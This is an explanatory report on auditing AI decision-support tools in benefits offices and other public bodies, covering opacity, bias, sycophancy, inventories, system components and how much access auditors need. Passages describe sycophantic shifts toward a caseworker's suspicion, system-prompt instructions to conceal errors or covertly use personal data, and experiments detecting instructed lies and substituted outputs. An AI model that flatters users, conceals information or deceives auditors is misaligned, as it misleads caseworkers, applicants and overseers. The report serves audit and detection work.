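# Auditing AI decision-support systems in institutions: opacity, sycophancy and bias

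## What an audit of a decision-support system checks

A decision-support system is an AI tool that scores, ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Benefits offices, employers, banks, hospitals, courts and police forces use these tools to handle more cases than their staff could read in full. For example, a fraud team opens the highest-scoring claims first, a recruiter looks at the top of a ranked list, and an official reads a two-paragraph summary instead of a long transcript. An audit is a structured check of such a system against stated criteria, by someone who reports the result to others.

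Many older tools, such as the risk models that child welfare agencies have used, produce a single number for each case. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate text, can work on the case file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that its practitioner co-authors saw promise in this, because the models can extract warning signs and the likely course of a case from the documents. The study also found that the models cannot replicate how caseworkers reach decisions, through discussion and repeated revision.

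British ministries already use or test both types. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in which a model helps pick benefit claims for review and staff decide each case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for officials who decide the claims.

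Sources disagree about whether a summary influences a decision. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the tool is only an aid to casework and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, argues that the summary does influence the decision, because the tool writes new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only point to existing text. The opinion is more convincing, because an official who relies on the summary may never weigh a fact that it leaves out, regardless of who signs the decision.

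In an invented example, a benefits office has bought an assistant from a supplier, which built it on a language model that another company trained. The assistant reads each application with its attachments, writes a summary, gives a probability that the applicant is ineligible, and recommends some files for fast approval. Caseworkers can type remarks and questions to it, and a caseworker signs every decision. Fast approval is the favourable output, since the applicant gets the money sooner and answers fewer questions. A high probability of ineligibility is the unfavourable output, because a caseworker who sees 0.8 will probably ask for more documents.

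### Supplier tests and audits

The supplier will have tested the assistant before selling it, and may have impressive results. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* reports an evaluation with 125 caseworkers in which a chatbot improved the accuracy of decisions by about 40 per cent. An auditor would ask how accurate decisions were before, who chose the cases, who marked the answers, and whether the gain was equally large for different groups of claimants.

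In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that the organisation's information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. An audit can combine verification, which checks whether a specific claim (such as the 40 per cent figure) is true, with evaluation, which measures properties of the system or the organisation, including those the supplier has made no claims about. A company's own staff are well placed to do both because they can see everything, but they have an interest in the result. Outsiders may not have that interest, but they often lack the access they need.

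Even a supplier that tests its product honestly can miss what the benefits office needs to know. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list reasons why tests before deployment fall short: cases change over time, users adapt to the outputs, and people find unplanned uses. The office also runs the product on its own claimants, with its own forms and staff, which the supplier's test may not have covered.

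The words "stated criteria" in the definition are important. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in US criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across racial groups, meaning roughly that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data but different tests of fairness, and an auditor who does not name the test in advance risks the same dispute.

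Audits differ in who carries them out and who pays:

- In an **internal audit**, an organisation's own staff examine its system.
- In a **commissioned audit**, the organisation hires an outsider, and a contract sets the scope.
- In an **independent audit**, the auditor has no contract with the organisation under examination. Regulators, journalists, academics and non-profit groups do this work.

The literature draws these distinctions but does not agree on the labels. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired outsider "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation did not hire. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) distinguishes first-, second- and third-party audits and counts those by the developer's contractors as second-party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one by the other side of a contract,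 such as a public body checking a product it is buying, and says that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes an audit by a paid outsider as self-assessment if there are no robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. A reader who sees "third-party audit" on a cover page therefore still has to find out who paid for the audit and who could change the text.

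The benefits office's assistant is built on another company's model, which further complicates the audit. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the companies that train the most capable models and leave aside those that only deploy them. They add a demanding condition that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An auditor can measure how the assistant treats the office's own files even if no one has audited the underlying model, but the measurements cover only the situations the auditor thought to test.

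### What the auditor is allowed to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what it lets an auditor do. Applied to the benefits office, their categories look like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, nothing else | Submits test applications and reads the summaries, probabilities and recommendations |
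| White-box | Can also inspect and retrain the model: its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a file) | Examines what happens inside the model when an applicant's nationality appears in a file |
| Outside-the-box | Can see documents, training data, logs and the supplier's own test results | Reads the contract, the standing instructions given to the model, and the records of past recommendations |

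Grey-box access covers many degrees of access between black-box and white-box. The auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale, so an auditor may have a great deal of it without any view of the model.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose analysts search for candidates on a bought-in platform called TalentClue and then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Neither the auditor nor the agency had access to the platform's rules for matching and ranking candidates. In Cen and Alur's terms, this was a retrospective audit, which examines a system's past behaviour. A prospective audit tests a system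 before its release or on cases that have not yet arisen, so the auditor must be able to query it.

More independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have something between white-box and grey-box, while researchers and civil society groups have only black-box access. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, but Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more.

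### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when outsiders, and often the institution itself, cannot see how it reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), and each calls for a different remedy.

Deliberate secrecy is the most familiar kind of opacity. A company may want to protect a trade secret, or a state body may fear that people will game the system. IBTimes UK reports, for example, that the DWP says some of the criteria in its model must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. A fraudster who knew the criteria could avoid them, but secrecy also keeps an honest claimant from learning why the department picked her file. A law or contract can require disclosure, if necessary only to an auditor.

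Burrell's second kind of opacity comes from a lack of technical skill. Disclosing code and model documentation does not help an institution if none of its staff can read them, so it also has to hire or train someone who can. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* notes that most welfare systems lack the resources to build AI tools themselves and often buy them from private companies, which can leave the agency in the weaker position.

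The remaining kind of opacity comes from the model's scale and complexity. A large language model contains billions of learned numbers, and none of them stands for "missing payslip" or "foreign surname". Even a skilled engineer with full access to the model cannot tell by reading these numbers why the assistant scored one applicant 0.3 and another 0.6. White-box methods recover part of the explanation. For the rest, an auditor varies the input, records the output, and looks for a pattern.

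Burrell wrote about algorithms, but the human part of decision support can be just as hard to see. Galdón-Clavell found that the Barcelona analysts kept no record of the keywords they searched for or their reasons for shortlisting one candidate over another, so no disclosure by the supplier would reveal those reasons. The agency also had no record of the profiles that the platform's search had left out.

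### Bias and sycophancy

In an audit, bias is a systematic difference in outputs between groups of people that the merits of their cases do not explain. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 applications from people born in the country and 1,000 from people born abroad, and the assistant recommends 400 of the first group and 300 of the second for fast approval. Only the part of this ten-percentage-point gap that the files do not explain is bias. If applicants born abroad more often left out a required document, some of the gap reflects the merits of their cases.

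Sycophancy concerns the person asking. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. The description is vivid but hard to audit, since an auditor can observe answers and cannot observe a pursuit. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule that works on the answers alone. An answer is sycophantic only if it meets all three of these conditions:

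1. The user gives a cue, open or implied, such as a belief, a preference or a leading question.
2. The answer shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift lowers the quality of the answer as a piece of reasoning: its factual grounding, its scrutiny of assumptions, its statement of uncertainty, or its coverage of the relevant alternatives.

In the benefits office, the cue is usually a caseworker's leaning, meaning the view he holds or signals before the system answers. For example, the assistant might put an application at 0.30 when one caseworker asks a neutral question, but at 0.55 when another types that she suspects undeclared income. The file contains nothing new, so the answer meets all three conditions. If she had attached a bank statement showing the income, the higher figure would be a proper response to evidence. There would also be no sycophantic shift if the assistant had courteously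 acknowledged her concern and stayed at 0.30.

The rule can apply even when every statement in a summary is true. For example, the summary could omit a landlord's letter that supports the applicant while the probability stays at 0.30. Li and colleagues count such omissions, and they warn that misleading but plausible answers can pass as correct when the stakes are high. Their evidence for the rule is still thin. They had annotators apply it to 48 items in a pilot, and they call for broader validation.

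The third condition causes most of the difficulty. The office wants the assistant to assess the file independently, although an experienced caseworker's suspicion may have some value as evidence and a good assistant should arguably consider it. If the figure of 0.55 already includes that suspicion, the caseworker mistakes her own opinion for a second one.

A single case file can look sound even when the system is biased or sycophantic. For any of the 700 applications from people born abroad that the assistant did not recommend, the summary mentions a missing payslip or a gap in the address history, and a reviewer would accept that reason. The bias becomes visible only when someone finds that the same missing payslip held back fewer applicants born in the country. Detecting sycophancy requires comparing the system's responses to different askers. The office's records will rarely contain that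 comparison, since one caseworker normally handles a file, so someone has to submit the file again with a different remark attached.

Quality control usually checks one file at a time. In the Home Office pilot, according to Parallel Parliament, specialists reviewed every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports a higher failure rate, 45 of 203 checked summaries, but notes that the marking form is unpublished, so the two rates may not measure the same thing. Such a review catches factual errors, but it would pass a set of accurate summaries that emphasised inconsistencies for one nationality and corroboration for another. Applicants cannot report such a pattern either because, according to Illingworth, nobody tells them about the summary or shows it to them.

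A comparison can also be too coarse to show a disparity. Galdón-Clavell found no statistically detectable difference between the outcomes of men and women across the whole Barcelona data, but among mid-salary vacancies, women were shortlisted at about 79 per cent of the men's rate. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data, and no comparison within the agency's own records could have revealed that.

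### The order of the work

Auditors of the benefits office first identify which tools the office runs, which model those tools use, and what instructions the supplier has given it. They then seek access to the system, since the tests they can run depend on the access they get. To test for bias, they compare outputs across groups of applicants. To test for sycophancy, they compare the answers that different askers receive about the same file. They also test how staff use the recommendations, because a skewed recommendation does less harm in an office that often overrules it than in one that never does. A supplier can change a model overnight, so auditors also have to confirm that they are testing the version caseworkers use. If the office or the supplier refuses to cooperate, auditors turn to the laws that require disclosure or audits, and they may need these laws as early as the first request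 for access. Finally, whoever receives the report has to judge how far to rely on it.

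## Finding out which systems are in use and what they consist of

An auditor of the benefits office needs a list of its tools before choosing any tests. The manager will name the assistant, because the office bought it under a contract and trained people to use it. She may not think of other tools that can affect what happens to an applicant, such as the fraud score that another department sends each week, the transcription feature that arrived with an update to the video-call software, or the free chatbot that a caseworker uses to reword letters.

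### Why official lists leave tools out

New York City has published a list of its agencies' algorithmic tools since 2020, and the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has twice audited how the city governs AI. His first audit, published in 2023, examined four agencies. According to City & State's *State comptroller*, agencies reported 23 tools to the city in 2020, but the public list contained only 16. The Department of Probation's tools were missing because the city had advised that they did not need to be disclosed. The Department of Education had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. Pilot tools could also stay off the list.

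Contractors' use of AI was another gap. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it used no AI itself but allowed approved façade inspectors to use it. The department did not think it was responsible for overseeing that use and kept no record of the inspectors' tools. A benefits office could be in the same position if an outside doctor drafts disability assessments with a language model.

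Because pilots are exempt, the wording of an agency's answer matters. A former analytics director of the New York Police Department wrote in Vital City that, as of March 2025, the department's official position was that it had permanently adopted no new AI system since Patternizr, a tool he had helped develop about ten years earlier. That statement doesn't cover any systems the department was only trying out, so an auditor should ask about trials separately.

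The Comptroller's follow-up, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had "partially implemented" all three of his 2023 recommendations, as Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had to set requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and it still had no agreed definition of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city has no complete inventory and relies on agencies to report their own tools, and that its risk assessments are voluntary or consultative. New laws required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. City Hall said it had budgeted six positions, but it had announced nothing further when City & State published its article.

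City officials describe the reporting more favourably. In citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), Alex Foard, speaking for the city's technology office, testified that agencies' compliance was 100 per cent in all four years. This probably means that every agency sent in an answer, since the city has no complete inventory to check the answers against. His questioner pointed out that reports before 2023 gave both the number of tools identified and the number reported, but later ones do not. Foard attributed the change to a transfer of responsibilities to the new technology office. Without both figures, outsiders can no longer see how many tools the city identified but did not report.

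A list of purchases would include some of the missing tools, but New York City has been slow to build one. In the progress report on its AI plan, the city changed the 12-month target for a directory of procured AI tools from "Complete" to "Initiate" (New York City, 2024). Even a full directory would miss AI that enters an office by two common routes.

One way AI enters an office is through an update to software the office already owns. The city's list for 2025 includes Adobe Photoshop, which can now use AI to remove a logo from a photograph, and Zoom, which captions meetings. Captions can matter when someone uses the transcript of an interview as evidence of what an applicant said. The office may have bought the software years before the vendor added the AI feature, so the contract file would not mention it.

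AI systems also come into use when staff turn to a general chatbot on their own initiative. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this use as private, but a minister's thinking about policy is hard to separate from his official role.

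Outsiders have had little success finding out what officials type into chatbots. In Britain, *New Scientist* filed a request and obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. The government then rejected wider requests as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch.

An auditor inside the benefits office can learn more by comparing several records. Invoices and expense claims show what the office and its staff have paid for. Network logs show which computers connect to chatbot services, although they miss a caseworker's own phone. The auditor can also ask each caseworker to go through the last ten files and describe every program involved. This will reveal more than asking "Which AI tools do you use?", because the answer does not depend on what the caseworker considers AI or official use. Staff will answer more honestly if the office promises not to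 discipline them for what they disclose.

### What a public register contains

Auditors can use public registers as a starting point and to check what an institution says. New York City must publish one each year under Local Law 35. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, reported by 19 of the 58 agencies that took part, compared with 55 tools for 2024. The increase could reflect wider use, more agencies taking part or more careful reporting, and nobody can separate these causes without a complete inventory.

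A tool has to meet three criteria to appear:

1. It uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
2. It makes decisions about policies and their implementation, or assists in making them.
3. Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

New York City officials have testified that AI applications and algorithmic tools are different categories, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The city's list includes Photoshop, but its guidance excludes an automated web form that applies a state law's eligibility rules to people seeking a benefit, because fixed rules do not count as data analysis. A programming mistake in that form could deny money to thousands of people, so an auditor of a benefits office should include fixed-rule programs in the inventory, whatever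 the local register requires.

Each entry has up to 18 fields, including the tool's purpose, the supplier, the data it uses, how often staff use it and how much autonomy it has. One informative entry covers the Administration for Children's Services' model for ranking open child-protection investigations by the predicted likelihood of severe harm. According to the entry, a quality team can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year and takes the highest-ranked ones, but neither the team nor the investigators see the scores. The entry also lists the data the agency used, which was 815,284 past observations for training the model and another 205,241 for testing it.

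The entry does not include the model's results on that test. The register has no field for accuracy, bias test results or model version, so a reader learns that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but not whether it works. Some entries contain even less information. The entry for Statara, a commercial dataset that the city uses to find people who may qualify for benefits, describes the training and input data as part of the vendor's proprietary processes. The entry for the Fire Department's facial recognition tool gives the supplier's name as "Not disclosable". City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) notes that the entry for HELIX, a health department tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, contains little about what staff ask it.

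Comparing entries with each other can expose further gaps. The Department of Social Services lists a Tenant Harassment Risk Model, which scores buildings from 0 to 100 to help a city team decide where to knock on tenants' doors. According to the entry, the Department of Housing Preservation and Development created the model, but that department reported no tools for 2025. Its report may be correct if it built the model without using it. An auditor would still ask the department about the model, because it probably holds the records of how it chose the weights.

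The UK publishes Algorithmic Transparency Records, the Netherlands has an algorithm register, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. AlgorithmWatch studied Britain, Germany and Switzerland and found their registers easy to obtain and useful for identifying particular tools, but they give only a limited picture of how the tools influence decisions inside government. Swiss media have repeatedly mentioned GovGPT, the Swiss government's own chatbot, but AlgorithmWatch did not find it on official government websites. A tool's absence from official pages is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it.

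### Taking one system apart

Once the assistant is on the list, the auditor has to find out what it consists of. The name on the contract covers at least six parts, and a change in any of them can alter what happens to an applicant:

- The **base model** is the language model that generates the text and the probability.
- The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the supplier writes and that the model receives before anything a caseworker types. It might tell the model to treat a missing document as a warning sign.
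- **Retrieved documents** are texts that the assistant looks up and adds to the model's input, such as the office's guidance on proof of income. If the guidance is out of date, the assistant may ask applicants for a form that the office has abolished.
- **User memory** is information that the assistant keeps from earlier sessions. A caseworker who once remarked that self-employed applicants hide income may find that view reflected in later summaries.
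- The **interface** determines what the caseworker sees first, and whether she sees a number, a colour or only a recommendation.
- The **output rule** turns the model's output into an action.

The output rule is easy to overlook because it may be a single line of code. Suppose the assistant recommends fast approval whenever the probability of ineligibility is below 0.25. An applicant at 0.22 gets the recommendation, but loses it if someone lowers the threshold to 0.20. An audit of the model would not detect this change, because the model, her file and her probability stay the same.

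Risk labels can obscure how much people's risks differ. The guidance in New York's register describes a system that calculates a person's risk of homelessness and labels it high if it is above 20 per cent and medium if it is from 5 to 20 per cent. If staff see only the label, they can't tell a person at 6 per cent from one at 19 per cent, though a person at 21 per cent is labelled high.

The same guidance distinguishes four levels of autonomy and illustrates them with a score of someone's need for supportive services. At the informative level, the score only informs the case manager. At the supervised level, the manager must confirm or replace the score before deciding. At the monitored level, the score takes effect unless a manager overrides it and records a reason. At the fully autonomous level, the software uses the score to enrol the person automatically. The auditor should check both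 the software's settings and the manager's description to establish the level, since the two may differ.

### Who holds the evidence

Different organisations can control the parts of a single system. AlgorithmWatch describes Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants that had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. The consultancy Accenture had partly developed it as a "wrapper", software around other companies' language models, in this case OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. A department that wanted to explain a Redbox answer might have needed evidence from its own staff, Accenture and a model company. By October 2025 the government was winding Redbox down, so an auditor starting late would also have had to find out who had kept the logs.

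The choice of base model affects how much an institution can find out about its system without anyone else's permission. GovGPT uses LLaMA, whose weights Meta has released, so the Swiss government could in principle let an auditor inspect the model directly. An office that uses a closed model through a supplier depends on both the supplier and the model's developer, and may have a contract only with the supplier.

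*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found 58 that examined how a system's parts work together. These audits look for faults between a system's components, between the system and its surroundings, and between AI systems. In the benefits office, the first kind might be an attachment losing a page on its way to the model. The second might be a caseworker reading "0.30" as a low risk when the office regards it as high. The third might be an error in the assistant's summary carrying over into the separate fraud score.

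Outside vendors took part in the audit in 25.9 per cent of the 58 documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, usually to help assemble the evidence rather than to lead. Most of the documents (65.5 per cent) proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and only 5.2 per cent concerned public services. Their literature search ended in November 2024, so the review misses more recent audits. It still suggests that an auditor of a benefits office will find few worked examples to copy, especially for work that depends on suppliers.

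That dependence can limit even a large company. Davis and colleagues cite an ethics audit of AI development at the drug maker AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. The audit assessed how this reliance restricted what the company and its auditors could examine. The benefits office has less bargaining power than AstraZeneca, so it should secure the right to evidence before it signs the contract.

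For the office's assistant, the requests could look like this:

| Component | Likely holder | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model company; the supplier knows which version it uses | Exact name and version, test results, notices of changes |
| System prompt | Supplier | Full text and every earlier version, with dates |
| Retrieved documents | Office for the texts, supplier for the search settings | Dated list of texts; log of the passages retrieved for sample files |
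| User memory | Supplier or model company | Whether memory is on, what it has stored about each caseworker, when it deletes entries |
| Interface | Supplier, with the office's settings | Screenshots of what caseworkers see, in order |
| Output rule | Supplier or office | Thresholds, who set them, and the reason for each change |

The last row often takes the longest to fill in, because the supplier may regard the threshold as the office's decision while the office believes it came with the product. If nobody can say who chose the threshold, the auditor has found a problem worth reporting.

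### Reading the system prompt

The system prompt deserves particular attention because an auditor can read it without technical training or access to the model's weights. It might contain an instruction such as "support the caseworker's assessment unless the file clearly contradicts it", which would be a likely cause of sycophancy.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for assessing system prompts and applied it to 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products. They marked each instruction as protective of users or as problematic, under eight headings that include truthfulness, privacy, manipulation and fairness. Almost every product (98.9 per cent) had at least one protective instruction, but only 23.9 per cent had them under all eight headings. About 40 per cent had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, often in the same prompt as protective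 ones.

Some of the problematic instructions would be serious in a benefits office. One was to ignore a trigger that made no sense and not tell the user. If the office's assistant treated an unreadable attachment this way, its summary would look complete, and the caseworker would have no reason to open the attachment herself. Another was to work a user's personal information into answers without revealing that the model had access to it. An auditor who found a similar instruction would know to look closely at user memory.

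The method is limited here because Lin and colleagues studied products such as general chatbots and coding assistants, where the user is usually the person whose interests are at stake. In the benefits office, the user is the caseworker, and the applicant never sees the assistant. An instruction to keep summaries short and decisive may suit a busy caseworker but remove doubts that would have helped the applicant. The auditor should therefore check how each instruction affects both people. The marks also describe only the text of the prompt, and a model may not follow its instructions, so the auditor has to test whether it does.

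Suppliers have some good reasons to keep prompts private. Lin and colleagues accept that publication could help attackers override the instructions, and that a prompt may contain valuable design work. They propose that developers submit prompts to independent auditors in confidence before release and receive a public certificate if the prompts meet a standard. The benefits office doesn't need to wait for a certification scheme, because its own auditor can read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings. A supplier that rejects this arrangement can no longer give the risk of publication as its reason, and the auditor should record the refusal in the report.

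## How much access an audit needs

Once the auditor knows who holds each part of the benefits office's assistant, she has to decide what access to request. Asking for everything makes a refusal more likely, but too little access can leave her main question unanswered. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone (black-box access) cannot support a rigorous audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the benefit of deeper access and found that it depends on the auditor's question.

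### The case against relying on queries alone

An application for benefits can combine any income, family situation and housing history with any wording. An auditor who can only send queries tests a tiny fraction of these combinations and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that such tests do not reliably find failures that only unusual inputs trigger.

Queries also show only the behaviour of the whole system. The assistant might have a filter that deletes offensive remarks from a summary before a caseworker sees it. An auditor with black-box access sees only the filtered text, so they can't tell whether the model wrote an acceptable summary or the filter cleaned up a bad one.

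A good test result can mislead because a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases alone. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations tend not to match how it produced the answer. If the assistant's explanation for a probability of 0.6 is a missing payslip, the auditor should check the explanation by adding the payslip and submitting the file again.

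White-box access allows more direct methods. An auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether behaviour the developer suppressed comes back. And she can examine the model's activations for signs of what information it has picked up.

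Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to illustrate this last method. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives different answers to users who reveal that they are conservative or liberal. If she can only query the model, she has to collect examples and look for a pattern, but with access to its activations she can also train a classifier on them to tell the two types of user apart. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

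That reassuring result is unlikely in the benefits office. A caseworker's typed suspicion is part of the model's input, so the activations will almost certainly contain some trace of it. Finding the trace would show only that the model could use the suspicion. The auditor would still have to test whether the suspicion changes the probability of ineligibility.

The auditor can use the records that come with outside-the-box access to decide where to look. If the supplier's tests never included applicants with foreign documents, she can start there. If an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, she can check for that group's biases. The records also show whether the supplier knew about a fault and how it responded. However, they can't show how the current version handles the office's own files, so the auditor still needs to run tests.

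Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques and did not measure how much each level of access improves an audit. Their conclusion that deeper access permits more scrutiny is hard to dispute, but an office with little bargaining power can't use it to decide which request to drop.

### Why suppliers refuse

Companies resist giving access to their models mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data, according to Goyal and colleagues. Both concerns apply in the benefits office. The supplier has paid to develop its system prompt and settings, and the logs contain applicants' incomes, addresses and illnesses.

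Ordinary query access also carries risks. Researchers have used it to work out hidden characteristics of a model, extract text from its training data, train other models on its answers, and find prompts that defeat its safeguards. A supplier may therefore worry that an auditor, or someone who steals the auditor's password, will copy or attack the product.

Protecting personal data is the strongest of these reasons to limit access, but the auditor can often avoid the problem by testing the system with invented applications. The risk of the model being copied is a weaker reason to refuse an auditor's queries, since the office's caseworkers already query it every day. Trade secrecy is a better reason to keep the model's weights on the supplier's servers than to stop an auditor from analysing them there.

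Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give an auditor access to a model while limiting the risk of leaks. The auditor can send her analysis to the supplier's servers through an interface that returns results without releasing the weights. She can develop her tests on a mock version of the model and then have them run on the real one. Or she can work in a secure room on the supplier's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts, which are standard in financial auditing, can cover whatever she learns. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

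Under these arrangements, a recipient could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, and nobody has yet settled how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure. A supplier may therefore have a good reason to reject a particular request, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for someone other than the supplier to rule on such objections.

Some companies have argued more broadly that auditors don't need to look inside a system. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which claimed while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues' experiment shows when outputs are enough, though it did not test access to source code.

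### How the experiment works

The experiment replaces the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The researchers choose an audit question and collect models or answers for which they already know the truth.
2. They give the probe a fixed amount of each resource: a level of access, a number of queries and a size.
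3. They train the probe on some of the examples and test it on others that it has not seen.
4. They repeat this for every combination of resources and compare the results.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final output. The next level adds the numerical score behind the output or, for a language model, a summary of the probabilities of the words in its reply. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation inside the model, starting with the one nearest the output and moving back towards the input. The probe's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters, represents the auditor's computing power.

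Comparing all the combinations shows whether one resource can replace another. If a probe with 100 queries and no internal access does as well as one with 50 queries and access to a hidden layer, an auditor who can't see inside the model can ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times. Their results are a lower bound on what each combination allows, since a better auditing method might achieve more.

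### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outputs. With f(x) as the model's output for a case x, and A as the group, the gap is

Δ = | average of f(x) where A = 1 − average of f(x) where A = 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked the person's group. During training they penalised the gap between groups in some classifiers and rewarded it in others, which produced a wide range of gaps. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, to estimate the gap in a classifier that was new to it.

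With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

These differences are large enough to matter in the benefits office, where the gap in fast approvals was 0.10 (40 per cent against 30 per cent). An error of 0.10 could make that gap appear to be zero or twice its actual size.

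The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them. At the office's rates, the measured gap has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points with 50 applications from each group, and about 2 points with 1,000 from each. Seeing the activations for the same applications would not increase the sample size.

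To find out how much of a gap in outcomes between groups is due to bias, the auditor also needs to see the case files or be able to change one detail in a test application. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

### Altered answers

In the second task, when the auditor submitted a case, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's output for a different case. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute outputs that reversed the prediction but came from similar cases with similar confidence.

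They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen altered answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 means the probe always scores altered answers as more suspicious than honest ones.

When the probe was given only the predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. A bare "yes" or "no" contains no sign of which case produced it. Averaged across query counts and probe sizes, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the numerical score was added, by another 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output, by almost nothing with the middle layer, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The last gain is plausible because an early layer may retain details of the case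 that later layers have lost.

Even with those gains, the average was only about 0.69, so internal access made detection possible but not reliable at every budget. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe could see more than the prediction.

How carefully the developer made the substitution also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers simply substituted the nearest case with the opposite prediction. The model's confidence in such cases was usually low, so its numerical scores revealed the substitution almost every time. An auditor who sees scores can catch a careless deception, but catching a careful one takes deeper access or another safeguard, such as canary queries, whose true outputs she already knows.

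### Lies by language models

The third task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

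Here, revealing the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A supplier that revealed only that layer would have given the auditor most of the benefit for this task.

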